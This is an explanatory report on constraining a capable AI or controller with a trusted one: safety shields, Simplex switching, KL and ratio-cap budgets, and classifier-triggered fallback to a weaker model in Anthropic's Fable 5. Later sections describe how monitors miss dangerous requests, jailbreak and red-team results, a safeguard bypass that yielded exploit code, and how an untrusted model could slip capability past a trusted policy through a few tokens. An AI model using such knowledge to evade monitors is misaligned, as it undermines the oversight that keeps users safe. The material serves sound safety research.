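# Hard switching and soft blending with a trusted policy

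## What it means to combine a capable policy with a trusted one

Combining a capable policy with a trusted one lets people use a powerful controller or AI system that they can't fully trust. A second system, usually weaker but with a better record on what matters, limits what the first can do. Engineers have built such pairs for aircraft, robots and language models, and the pairs differ mainly in how the limit works. Hard switching selects one system to act at each decision, or allows some options and forbids the rest. Soft blending makes the output depend on both systems at once, through a weight, a budget or a penalty.

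### Policies, and what "trusted" covers

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For example, a chess program's policy for its first move might be to open with the king's pawn 70% of the time and the queen's pawn 30% of the time. The probability of action a in situation s is usually written π(a | s).

A language model is a policy too. Its situation is the text so far, and its actions are tokens, the words and fragments of words that make up a reply. At each step the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one, and the process repeats with the longer text. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so a complete reply can also count as one action. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, treats a complete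 answer to a medical question as one action, while most methods that mix two models work token by token. A limit on each token is different from a limit on the whole reply, and the arithmetic below connects them.

"Trusted" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), a trusted policy only has to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. It may be slow, dull or wrong about everything else. For example, the trusted model in *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) was trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, so it has had little chance to memorise a novel still under copyright. It has 1.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), against 70 billion in the largest model it is paired with, and its prose is less fluent and more repetitive. Its training data is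 a reason to trust it not to copy protected text, but not a reason to trust its medical advice.

A model's output also depends on the situation. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) point out in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* that even a model never trained on a protected text will reproduce it if the user pastes it into the prompt and asks for a copy.

### Ways to join two policies

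The main mechanisms fall into five groups. In the table, a monitor is the test that determines whether the capable policy's proposal is used, and a fallback is the trusted action, controller or model used instead when the proposal fails the test.

| Way of combining | What happens | Hard or soft |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one | The monitor passes the proposal, or the fallback acts instead | Hard |
| Forbid options | A mask removes some actions before the capable policy picks | Hard |
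| Alter a proposal | A calculation moves the action to a nearby safe one, or a trusted model edits a draft | Between the two |
| Mix probabilities | The output comes from a distribution computed from both policies | Soft |
| Penalise distance in training | The training score falls as the capable policy departs from the trusted one | Soft |

Projection is hard to classify as either hard switching or soft blending. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines it alongside replacement and masking for controllers that learn by trial and error. A replacement action need not depend on what the capable policy proposed, whereas projection returns the safe action closest to the proposal. The boundary of the safe region is as hard as any switch, but the resulting action depends on both the boundary and the proposal.

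A hard switch does not by itself provide a hard guarantee. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "hard guarantee" for methods that execute only verified actions, in both training and operation, using a model that covers everything relevant to safety. Below these they place probabilistic guarantees, under which an unsafe action may occasionally get through, and soft constraints, which carry no formal guarantee. A hard switch that depends on a fallible monitor offers at most a probabilistic guarantee. A cap on probabilities can rest on an exact theorem even though its mechanism is soft.

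The last row of the table also differs from the others in when the trusted policy is used. A training penalty changes the capable policy itself, which can then run without the extra computation of a second policy. However, this requires access to the training process, and the result depends on what the policy learned. Constraints on outputs leave the capable policy unchanged and intervene while it runs. The operator can tighten or loosen them without retraining, an advantage that Prinster and colleagues stress, but must run the trusted policy repeatedly. This can add little time when the trusted model is small. He and colleagues report that their 1.8-billion-parameter model made the 70-billion-parameter one run only about 1.1 times slower. Some methods can be used both during and after training, such as a shield that replaces a robot's unsafe actions while it learns and stays in place afterwards.

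Hard and soft methods have largely separate origins. The best-known source of the switching methods is the Simplex architecture from control engineering, which Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) described in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* as a way to change control software safely while the system is running. Lui Sha generalised the idea in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", in which a simple controller that engineers can verify takes over from a complex one that they cannot when the complex one threatens stability. The blending methods for language models draw more on KL control, in which an agent pursues reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied KL control to neural networks that generate sequences, treating the next token as the action and the tokens so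 far as the situation. They used it to compose melodies and design molecules. Their prior policy was a frozen copy of the network from before reward training, which they used to preserve what the network had learned from data because they did not fully trust their hand-written rewards. Researchers later used such copies to guard against bad behaviour.

### Four questions for every mechanism

The safety check that Krasowski and colleagues describe may reject a safe action but never approves an unsafe one. This guarantee holds only if the model of the system behind the check is right.

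How much useful performance does the constraint remove? This is capability loss. Every safe action that an overcautious check rejects adds to it.

Leakage is the amount of the capable policy's unwanted behaviour that still reaches the output. People sometimes say that a constraint "leaks capability", which can mean either that useful ability is lost or that dangerous ability gets through. These problems call for opposite repairs, since loosening a constraint to recover useful ability will often let more dangerous ability through. This report therefore uses "capability loss" for the loss of useful ability and "leakage" only for dangerous ability that gets through.

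An inherited flaw is a fault in the trusted policy, or in a monitor or mask built from it, that shows up in the combined system. The pasted novel is an example. A constraint that keeps the capable model close to a trusted model does not prevent outputs that the trusted model would readily produce.

### Measuring distance from the trusted policy

Soft methods need a number for how far the combined policy has moved from the trusted one. Write π for the combined policy, τ for the trusted policy and y for a possible output. The commonest measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

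KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / τ(y) ), summed over all outputs y.

The divergence of π from τ is the average logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under π to its probability under τ, taken over the outputs that π produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the trusted policy answers yes or no with equal probability and the combined policy answers yes 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

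The order of the two policies matters. If π gives any probability to an output that τ would never produce, the ratio is infinite and so is KL(π‖τ). A finite budget therefore prevents π from producing any such output, which is the main reason Cohen and colleagues give for preferring this measure. KL(τ‖π) does not have this property. If π gave 10% of its probability to outputs that τ never produces and kept τ's proportions in the remaining 90%, KL(τ‖π) would be only 0.11 nats.

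A ratio cap is a stricter limit. It requires π(y)/τ(y) ≤ r for every output, so no output can be more than r times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. The cap in nats is the natural logarithm of r, so a cap of 1 nat is a ratio of about 2.72. In the yes-or-no example, the largest ratio is 1.8, or 0.59 nats. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that the KL divergence never exceeds the logarithm of the largest ratio. A ratio cap of K nats therefore implies a KL limit of K nats, but not the reverse. The rare-event calculation below shows how far the logarithm of the largest ratio can exceed the KL limit.

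Language models add one complication, since each reply is a long series of decisions. The chain rule for KL divergence handles it. The probability of a reply is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so

KL over whole replies = the expected sum, over token positions, of the KL between the two policies' next-token distributions,

where the expectation runs over text that π itself writes. He and colleagues build their guarantee on this rule: if the budgets for the separate steps add up to no more than K, the whole reply stays within K. A budget of 0.005 nats per token comes to 1 nat over 200 tokens and 10 nats over 2,000. Ratio caps accumulate in a similar way, because the ratios multiply and their logarithms add.

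Per-token figures can therefore mislead, and Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to consider the total. An average over tokens also hides where the differences lie. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) compared language models on competition mathematics before and after reinforcement learning (training by reward), using a symmetric measure related to KL divergence. Under the more conservative of two training recipes, more than 98% of token positions had almost no divergence.

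The team then switched between the two models token by token, at the positions where they disagreed. When the original model wrote the text and the trained model supplied fewer than 4% of the tokens, accuracy rose from about 8% to about 25%, the trained model's own level. When the trained model wrote the text and the original supplied about 5% of the tokens, accuracy fell back to about 8%. The original model was not there as a safeguard, but a trusted policy used in the same way could remove nearly all the gain while leaving 95% of the text untouched. An untrusted model could likewise bring most of its ability into a text that the trusted model mostly wrote, by supplying a few words at the positions that matter most.

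### What a budget allows for a rare event

Suppose we want to avoid one kind of bad output, such as a working exploit or a passage copied from a novel. The trusted policy produces it with small probability e. How large can its probability q become under a KL budget of K?

Sort every possible output into two bins, bad and not bad. Such sorting discards information, and it can never increase a KL divergence. This is the data processing inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës prove for a whole family of divergences. The divergence between the sorted policies is the divergence between two biased coins, one that lands on "bad" with probability q and one with probability e. It cannot exceed the divergence between the full policies, which is at most K, so

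q ln(q/e) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−e)) ≤ K.

The left side is zero when q = e and grows as q rises above e, so q is largest when the two sides are equal. For e = 0.1% and K = 1 nat, the largest permitted q is about 22%. For the same e, a ratio cap of 1 nat allows q up to 2.72 × 0.1%, or 0.27%.

| Probability under the trusted policy | Most that KL ≤ 1 nat allows | Most that a ratio cap of 1 nat allows |
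|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 2.7% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 0.27% |
| 0.0001% | 9.5% | 0.00027% |

The 22% bound is tight, because a policy can reach it by making every bad output 221 times as likely as it is under the trusted policy and scaling every other output down to 78% of its former probability. The log ratio is then about 5.4 on 22% of the new policy's outputs and about −0.25 on the rest, which averages to 1 nat. KL divergence limits only this average, so a small limit still allows a very large ratio on a minority of outputs, whereas a ratio cap applies to every output and forbids the factor of 221.

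Even a KL budget of 0.1 nats allows a bad output that has a one-in-a-thousand chance under the trusted policy to occur about 3.7% of the time. Making that output a thousand times rarer under the trusted policy cuts the probability allowed by the ratio cap a thousandfold, but cuts the probability allowed by the KL budget by little more than half, as the last row of the table shows. A budget of ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, lets the one-in-a-thousand output become certain under either measure.

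All these figures are upper bounds. A policy within 1 nat of the trusted one may well produce the bad output less often than the trusted policy does, and training pushes its probability towards the bound only if the bad output earns reward. Vyas and colleagues also prove that a KL limit protects almost as well as a ratio cap when the log ratio stays close to its average on nearly all outputs. An operator who wants to rely on this result has to check that condition, since the KL limit alone does not ensure it.

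The same algebra applies when the event is good. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, applies the two-bin argument to correct answers to find how far a model must move before it solves a problem it used to fail. A ratio cap that protects against rare harms therefore also limits rare successes. If the trusted policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a ratio cap of 1 nat limits the combined policy to 0.27% success, while a KL budget of 1 nat would permit up to 22%.

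How much of the capable policy's advantage is lost under the cap depends on where that advantage lies. Raising the probability of a good answer from 40% to 90% takes a ratio of only 2.25, which fits under the cap. Some evidence suggests that gains on single tokens are often this mild. *Sparse but Critical* reports that even at the positions where the two models diverged most, the trained model's most likely token was among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time. But the ratios multiply along the reply, so a few dozen modest changes in probability can produce a solution that the trusted policy would almost never have written.

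## Replacing unsafe actions with a trusted controller's

A shield aims to rule out bad actions, whereas the budgets described above limit how likely a bad output can become. The shield checks each proposed action before it takes effect and substitutes a trusted one if the check fails. Engineers also call a shield a safety filter or a runtime assurance system. Most of the theory concerns vehicles and robots, because engineers can use physics to calculate where an action will lead.

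### How a shield keeps a system safe

Suppose a delivery robot is driving towards a wall and its capable policy proposes full speed ahead. The monitor uses a model of the robot to calculate every position and speed the robot could have one step later, allowing for uncertainties such as a slippery floor. It then checks whether the fallback, which brakes, could still stop the robot before the wall in every case. If so, the robot carries out the proposal. Otherwise, the fallback brakes now, and the capable policy makes a new proposal at the next step.

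For a situation s and a proposed action a, Krasowski and colleagues write the rule as

executed action = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise.

Here φ is the monitor, which returns 1 for an action it has verified and 0 for any other, and ψ supplies the replacement. The replacement can come from a trusted controller, a random draw among the verified actions, or a person.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) defines a recoverable set R as a set of states that contains no unsafe state and in which the fallback, started anywhere in R, keeps the system. The monitor passes a proposal only if it leads to a state in R. If the system is in R at some step, the next state is also in R, either because the monitor checked the proposal or because the proposal failed and the fallback acted instead. So a system that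 starts in R stays there and never reaches an unsafe state.

The argument holds whatever the capable policy does, even if it is broken or trying to crash the robot. This is the main attraction of shields for anyone who wants to use a system they don't trust.

Checking only that the next state is safe is not enough, as Miller and colleagues show with an example that has three states: a start, a middle state and a crash. The capable controller moves the system from the start to the middle, and the monitor allows this because the middle state is not itself unsafe. From there, every action leads to the crash, including the fallback's. Looking further ahead does not solve the problem, because a longer chain of doomed states can always separate the mistake from the crash. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not hit it yet, but no driver can prevent the crash.

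### What the proof takes for granted

The monitor's model has to cover everything the real system might do, but it can be much simpler than that system if it errs towards including too many possible outcomes. Krasowski and colleagues say that provably safe methods do not apply if no such model exists. The monitor also needs to know the current state to within a known error, so both the perception system and the controls of a self-driving car need verification. Someone also has to define "unsafe". Developers of autonomous vehicles often settle for "legal" safety, under which a collision that another driver makes unavoidable does not count as a violation.

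The fallback has to work from every state in R, including the difficult ones near the edge, but it does not have to be good at the task. Braking to a halt is enough for a delivery robot, but not for an aeroplane in flight.

The switch also has to happen in time, because digital controllers check the state at intervals and the system keeps moving between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common remedy, which is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on the fastest possible change of state and the length of a timestep. A car with a top speed of 20 metres per second and a check every 0.05 seconds can travel one metre between checks, so the fallback needs to take over at least a metre early.

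### Three rules for deciding when to switch

The Simplex architecture switches to a fallback controller when the system is about to leave a recoverable region that engineers calculated in advance. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that engineers certify both the fallback and the switching logic before deployment, so bugs in the advanced controller cannot make the system unsafe. A Simplex system also needs a rule for switching back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the fallback keeps control for a minimum "dwell time", long enough for the system to stabilise.

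Calculating the whole recoverable region takes a lot of computation, and for some methods the amount grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Model predictive shielding avoids this by checking one plan at a time. At each update, the monitor simulates the capable policy for a single control interval and then the fallback for several seconds. The plan passes if the simulated path stays safe and ends somewhere the fallback can remain safely indefinitely, such as a parking space. If the plan fails, the fallback takes over. This is safe because the plan that passed at the previous update already included a safe fallback path from the current state.

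A third method, gatekeeper, runs the same simulation for many possible switching times and picks the latest safe one. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) proves that gatekeeper leaves the capable controller in charge in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in others. In one of the paper's simulations, a robot must travel down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The only shelter is a pocket in the side wall. Under model predictive shielding, the robot retreated to the pocket each time the obstacle approached and never reached its goal. Under gatekeeper, it waited for one pass and then drove to the goal, because the monitor could verify a plan in which the fallback took over later. The capable controller was in charge for 87.5% of steps under gatekeeper and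 55.3% under model predictive shielding. In a highway test, the figures were 100% and 67.5%.

Gatekeeper's search took about 11 milliseconds per decision in the hallway, compared with 1.3 for model predictive shielding, although running the simulations in parallel removed the difference. A more serious drawback is that the monitor has to predict up to ten seconds of the capable policy's behavior. This is easy for the conventional controllers in these tests, but a policy that behaved differently in the real world than in the simulator could invalidate the plan, so gatekeeper gives up some of the proof's independence from the capable policy.

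### The benchmark that favoured replacement

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement with masking and with projection to the nearest verified action, using the same safety check for all three. The two simulated tasks were balancing an inverted pendulum and steadying a quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane under random disturbances. They trained five reinforcement learning algorithms with each method, using ten random seeds for each algorithm.

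Replacement, projection and masking all prevented every safety violation. Learners without a shield kept violating the limits even after training had levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest reward on average and intervened least often. Projection tended to leave the quadrotor at the edge of the safe region, where few safe actions remained for the next step, and small numerical errors sometimes left the calculation without a solution. Masking did well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor, because it could only represent box-shaped sets of safe actions.

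This comparison replaced unsafe actions with random draws from the verified actions, not with a trusted controller's choices. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of a good monitor than for that of a skilful fallback, although Krasowski and colleagues report that a fixed failsafe controller was also among the best options when they combined it with a penalty.

Krasowski and colleagues subtracted a constant penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervened. Without a penalty, a learner that proposes an unsafe action receives the replacement action's reward, so training does little to discourage unsafe proposals. The penalty raised reward and reduced interventions for both replacement and projection, and the penalised learners outperformed the average learner without a shield. They warn that the penalty could fail elsewhere if a policy learns an unintended way to avoid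 it.

The study dates from 2022 and covers two small stabilisation tasks. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites the 2022 ranking as the recent evidence for replacement. In 2026, Kim and colleagues tested rules for using a fallback but did not repeat the three-way comparison.

### When a shield costs no performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect shield need not reduce performance. An action counts as safe if every state it might lead to is one from which some policy could avoid failure forever. A perfect shield always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe.

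A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a policy can choose between an unsafe action A, worth 10 points, and two safe actions, B worth 7 and C worth 4. The filter replaces A with C, so a policy that learns with the filter in place gets only 4 points for choosing A. It therefore learns to choose B, the best safe action. The general proof applies this reasoning at every state. Because the filter maps the full set of actions onto exactly the set of safe ones, finding the best action through the filter is the same problem as finding the best safe action without it. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind therefore converges here too, and in the limit it matches the best policy that never fails.

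The example also shows what the theorem leaves out. The filtered policy earns 7 points, while an unrestricted policy would earn 10. The safety requirement itself causes this loss, and the theorem doesn't count it because Oh and colleagues compare the filtered policy with the best safe policy. If the filter is too cautious and also replaces B, every action earns 4 and the policy has nothing to learn. A policy that learned without the filter will choose A and receive 4, even under a perfect filter. Miller and colleagues make the same point about shields added after training, which matters because people will often want to shield a capable policy that already exists.

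A perfect filter is also hard to build, because it needs the exact boundary between states that some controller could keep safe and states that none could. Its replacement actions need not help with the task, but they must keep the system safe wherever that is possible. An ordinary shield guarantees safety only in states that its own fallback can handle, which is usually a smaller set. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard method of computing the full set of states that can be kept safe does not scale beyond six continuous variables.

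Their experiments used two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of robot simulations. In one, a car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls. In the other, it had to drive fast laps around a circle inside a walled square. Because the car's observations had 40 or 72 dimensions, they trained a fallback and tried two approximate filters. One simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepted the action if the car could come safely to a stop. The other used a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe.

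With the simulation-based filter, the cars committed no violations while learning either task, across five random seeds. With the neural filter they committed some, but fewer than under two standard methods without a filter. Both filters matched or exceeded the final performance of the unfiltered methods, and the simulation-based filter gave the best results on the circle task. The zero count covers only the task policy's training, which ran for 100,000 to 150,000 steps. The fallback needed two million training steps of its own. The simulation-based filter was also not perfect in the theorem's sense, because it could reject an action that a better fallback would have made safe. The results suggest that a reasonably permissive filter can be enough, at least when stopping is always safe.

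### Chattering and overcautious filters

In practice, a common complaint is chattering, in which the controller pushes the system towards a limit, the filter pushes it back, and the cycle repeats. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) measured this on a small drone whose filter changed each unsafe command by as little as possible. Near the boundary, the drone swung back and forth by an average of 16.3 centimetres. Minimising the filter's corrections over the next ten steps, instead of only the next one, reduced the swing to 3.6 centimetres.

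Chattering can also make the system unsafe. The filter's guarantee depends on a model that engineers fitted to the drone's normal behaviour. Rapid reversals may fall outside the conditions they measured, in which case the guarantee may not hold.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) adds worn actuators, interrupted equipment and uncomfortable passengers to the list of drawbacks. It suggests either hysteresis, which returns control only once the system is further inside the safe region than it was when the fallback took over, or a gradual handover between the two controllers. Gradual handover is harder to certify formally, which is partly why *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) favours Simplex for real-time systems with limited computing power. The drawback of hysteresis and dwell times is that they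 keep the weaker controller in control after the danger has passed.

These reports are consistent with the theorem. Chattering typically occurs when the capable controller doesn't account for the filter, whereas the theorem concerns policies that learn with the filter in place. Even a policy trained with the filter will learn to avoid chattering only if chattering lowers its reward.

Filters can also be overcautious. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the capable controller moves back and forth between two safe states forever. The fallback would crash from one of those states, so that state is not recoverable. A correct shield therefore keeps the system safe but never lets the capable controller act.

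Miller and colleagues train the switch itself, rewarding it for using the capable controller and penalizing it for any violation. They show that the best switching policy will be safe if the penalty outweighs all the reward the system could collect, even when the violation comes late and the learner discounts it. With their settings for a 400-step task, the penalty must be roughly 1,500 times the largest reward for a single step. In simulated vehicle and aircraft scenarios, the trained switch had no violations and often used the capable controller over 50% more than lookahead methods did. In two of the five types of scenario, however, one of the lookahead methods used the capable controller more. The safety guarantee applies only to the best possible switching policy, which training may not find, so they tested the switch after each round of training and kept only versions that were safe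 in those tests.

### Monitors that make mistakes

A monitor causes leakage when it misses a dangerous action and capability loss when it rejects a harmless one. Suppose that 1% of a policy's proposals are dangerous, and that the monitor misses 5% of those and rejects 2% of the harmless ones. In 1,000 decisions it will reject about 20 harmless actions and catch 9 or 10 dangerous ones, so about two-thirds of its interventions will be unnecessary. If its errors are independent, there is still about a 39% chance that at least one dangerous action gets through. The errors may well not be independent, because a policy that earns reward for dangerous actions during training will come to favour the ones that the monitor misses.

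Many recent monitors are neural networks that give each proposed action a safety score, and the fallback takes over when the score drops below a threshold. A fixed threshold is unreliable in situations unlike the training data. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents a method that adjusts the threshold during operation. After each step, the method compares the score with a better estimate based on the next observation. If the score exceeded that estimate by more than the current margin, the step counts as an error.

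The margin depends on an internal level that changes after every step. With a target error rate of 20% and the chosen learning rate, each error lowers the level by 0.04, which widens the margin, and each step without an error raises it by 0.01, which narrows the margin. The level can hold steady only if one step in five is an error, so the long-run error rate has to settle at 20%. After 1,000 steps, the error rate will be within about two percentage points of the target if the level started at 20%.

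This guarantee holds even when conditions change, but it is much weaker than the induction proof. It allows a steady rate of errors, and it applies to the learned score, not actual collisions. The better estimate comes largely from the same network one step later, so a hazard that the network misses at both steps may never count as an error. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee "soft" and do not certify the fallback.

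The method was tested on a Safety Gymnasium task in which a simulated car uses camera images to reach a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles. The figures are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each.

| Controller | Steps with a negative learned safety score | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable policy alone | 287.2 | none | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
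| Adaptive, 20% target | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, 10% target | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

The adaptive threshold is clearly better than the fixed one. At the 20% target, it cut unsafe steps by about three-quarters while the car reached slightly more goals. But with either filter, the car reached about 80% fewer goals than it did without one. Oh and colleagues' results look very different, most likely because their policies learned with the filter in place, whereas Huriot and colleagues added a filter to a policy that had learned without one. The camera images and moving obstacles also made the task harder, so the two studies are not a controlled comparison.

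An error rate also ignores severity, so a near miss moves the threshold as far as a catastrophe does. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, scale the adjustment to the severity of the violation, so a serious one widens the margin sharply. They prove limits on both the long-run frequency of violations and their average cost, and in their experiments both were substantially lower than with the standard method. Because these limits are still averages over a long run, they are useful for a machine that can survive its mistakes and adapt, but not where the first serious violation ends the run.

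### When the fallback itself is flawed

A flaw in the fallback matters only when the monitor switches control to it, which is usually when the system is already close to danger. Testing the fallback on typical situations can therefore be misleading. Suppose it fails in 0.1% of all situations but in 10% of those where it takes over. From the test results, we would expect one failure per 1,000 takeovers instead of 100.

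The effect of a fallback's poor braking depends on whether the monitor's model accounts for it. If it does, the recoverable set shrinks and the fallback takes over earlier, so the system stays safe but makes less use of the capable policy. Kim and colleagues name this as a limitation of all the backup-based methods they compare. If the brakes are worse than modeled, the monitor will approve states from which the fallback can't recover, and the induction proof fails at the step where the fallback acts.

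Learned filters are especially vulnerable to this because the monitor and the fallback often share errors. In the system that Huriot and colleagues tested, the fallback chooses the action that the safety network scores highest. Where the network is unreliable, the adaptive threshold correctly switches control to the fallback, but the fallback depends on the same unreliable scores. More caution therefore means more time under a fallback that may be wrong. In the car task, the fallback was already in control for over 40% of steps.

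One remedy is to check the fallback's actions too. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace advance verification of the fallback with checks during operation, so the fallback can be an unverified neural network. They prove that the architecture is safe, and in one case study it prevented collisions within groups of simulated F-16 aircraft even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. Miller and colleagues, however, classify the method as safe only if the fallback can recover from every safe state, which is the assumption most likely to fail near the edge of the safe region.

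## Handing risky requests to another language model

Some chat services apply switching to whole requests. The monitor is a classifier, a separate AI system trained to sort text into categories, which checks the conversation while it is in progress. The fallback is a different and usually weaker language model, which answers instead if the classifier detects a dangerous request.

A verified shield relies on a physical model, and conversation has no equivalent. The classifier learns from examples, so it makes mistakes. In some subjects, the text of a request isn't enough to tell whether it is dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose developers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Two people can send the same request for opposite purposes, and a classifier that sees only the text has to treat them alike.

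### How Claude Fable 5 switches

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, would answer any request that Fable 5's classifiers flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Users would see a notice whenever Opus 4.8 answered instead.

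Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, describes a two-stage monitor for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe sends anything suspicious to a language model trained as a classifier, and the two verdicts together determine whether the request is blocked. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page can trigger a switch even if the user typed nothing unusual.

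In Anthropic's apps, the fallback answers automatically unless the user has turned switching off. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal unless they opt in to the fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that, for those who opt in, requests that follow a blocked one in the same conversation usually go straight to the fallback for about an hour, which avoids paying for attempts that the classifier would probably block again. This resembles the dwell time in a Simplex controller and has the same drawback, since harmless follow-up questions also go to the weaker model.

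The classifier can also fire partway through an answer. If the answer is streaming, the user keeps the text that has already arrived, and the fallback model continues from there. Unlike a shield, this monitor can let part of the capable model's answer through before it triggers the switch.

Since the launch, Anthropic has rerouted biology requests to the newer Opus 5, while offensive cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic sets the rules separately for each model and subject. For example, a flagged request to Claude Sonnet 5.5, a less capable model than Fable, can fall back to the older Sonnet 5. A request for a model to write out its internal reasoning has no recommended fallback, so it remains refused. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps the two-name arrangement. The public gets Fable 5.2 with strong cyber and biology safeguards,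 and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2.

### Why the weaker model counts as trusted

The fallback is trusted mainly because it can do less, and it isn't clearly better behaved. In Anthropic's tests of single harmful requests, Opus 4.8 gave a harmless response 97.5% of the time and Fable 5 96.9%. The difference in skill can be much larger. When Anthropic asked models to turn known Firefox crashes into working exploits, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

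On other tasks, switching models removes little ability. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software vulnerabilities from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. These scores show that Opus 4.8's ability to complete high-risk requests depends heavily on the task, although Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete them.

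A short calculation separates the monitor's contribution from the fallback's. Suppose the monitor catches a fraction d of dangerous requests, the capable model succeeds at a fraction c of those it receives, and the fallback succeeds at a fraction t. Then

harmful success rate = (1 − d)c + dt.

With the Firefox figures and a monitor that catches 99%, this is 0.9% + 8.7%, or 9.6%. The first term is leakage from the capable model, and the second is risk inherited from the fallback. Even a perfect monitor would reduce the total only to 8.8%. The real figure should be lower because Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but with a monitor this good, most of the remaining risk comes from the fallback.

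Anthropic's safety claim for cybersecurity is therefore that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 already does. The company applied the same standard when Amazon researchers got past the safeguards in June. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code to demonstrate an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Opus 4.8 and other less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. By this standard, the monitor's miss gave nobody a new ability.

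Switching to a fallback can also send a conversation to a model that is easier to attack. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reads the system card for Fable 5.1, the September update, as showing that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model.

### How many dangerous requests get through

Anthropic and outside testers measured the cyber safeguards in several ways before launch. A jailbreak is a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most or all tasks of a given kind.

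| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Exploit-writing benchmark, with no attempt to evade the monitor | Monitor flagged 407 of 410 runs |
| Single harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | Fable 5 complied with none |
| Automated attacker with up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short cyber tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 |
| Public bug bounty with about 100,000 attempts, on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two jailbreaks for specific tasks, none universal |
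| UK AI Security Institute, a few hours and then about two more days | Jailbreak for single questions, then some multi-step tasks, but no reliable completion of long ones |

In the first result, the monitor had a miss rate of 0.7% but took an average of 27 turns to flag a run. A long task gives the monitor many chances to detect a problem, but the capable model can keep working until it does. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber evaluations when the classifiers blocked responses outright, so the early turns may not have helped an attacker much.

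The second and last results measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. A fixed list of published jailbreaks tests whether the monitor recognises known attacks, while the institute's experts could adapt their attacks to what they saw. A miss rate measured on ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence of how the monitor would perform against a determined attacker. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them if a universal jailbreak became public. Such a delay is useful, but it provides much weaker assurance than a shield's proof.

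### Why most switched requests are harmless

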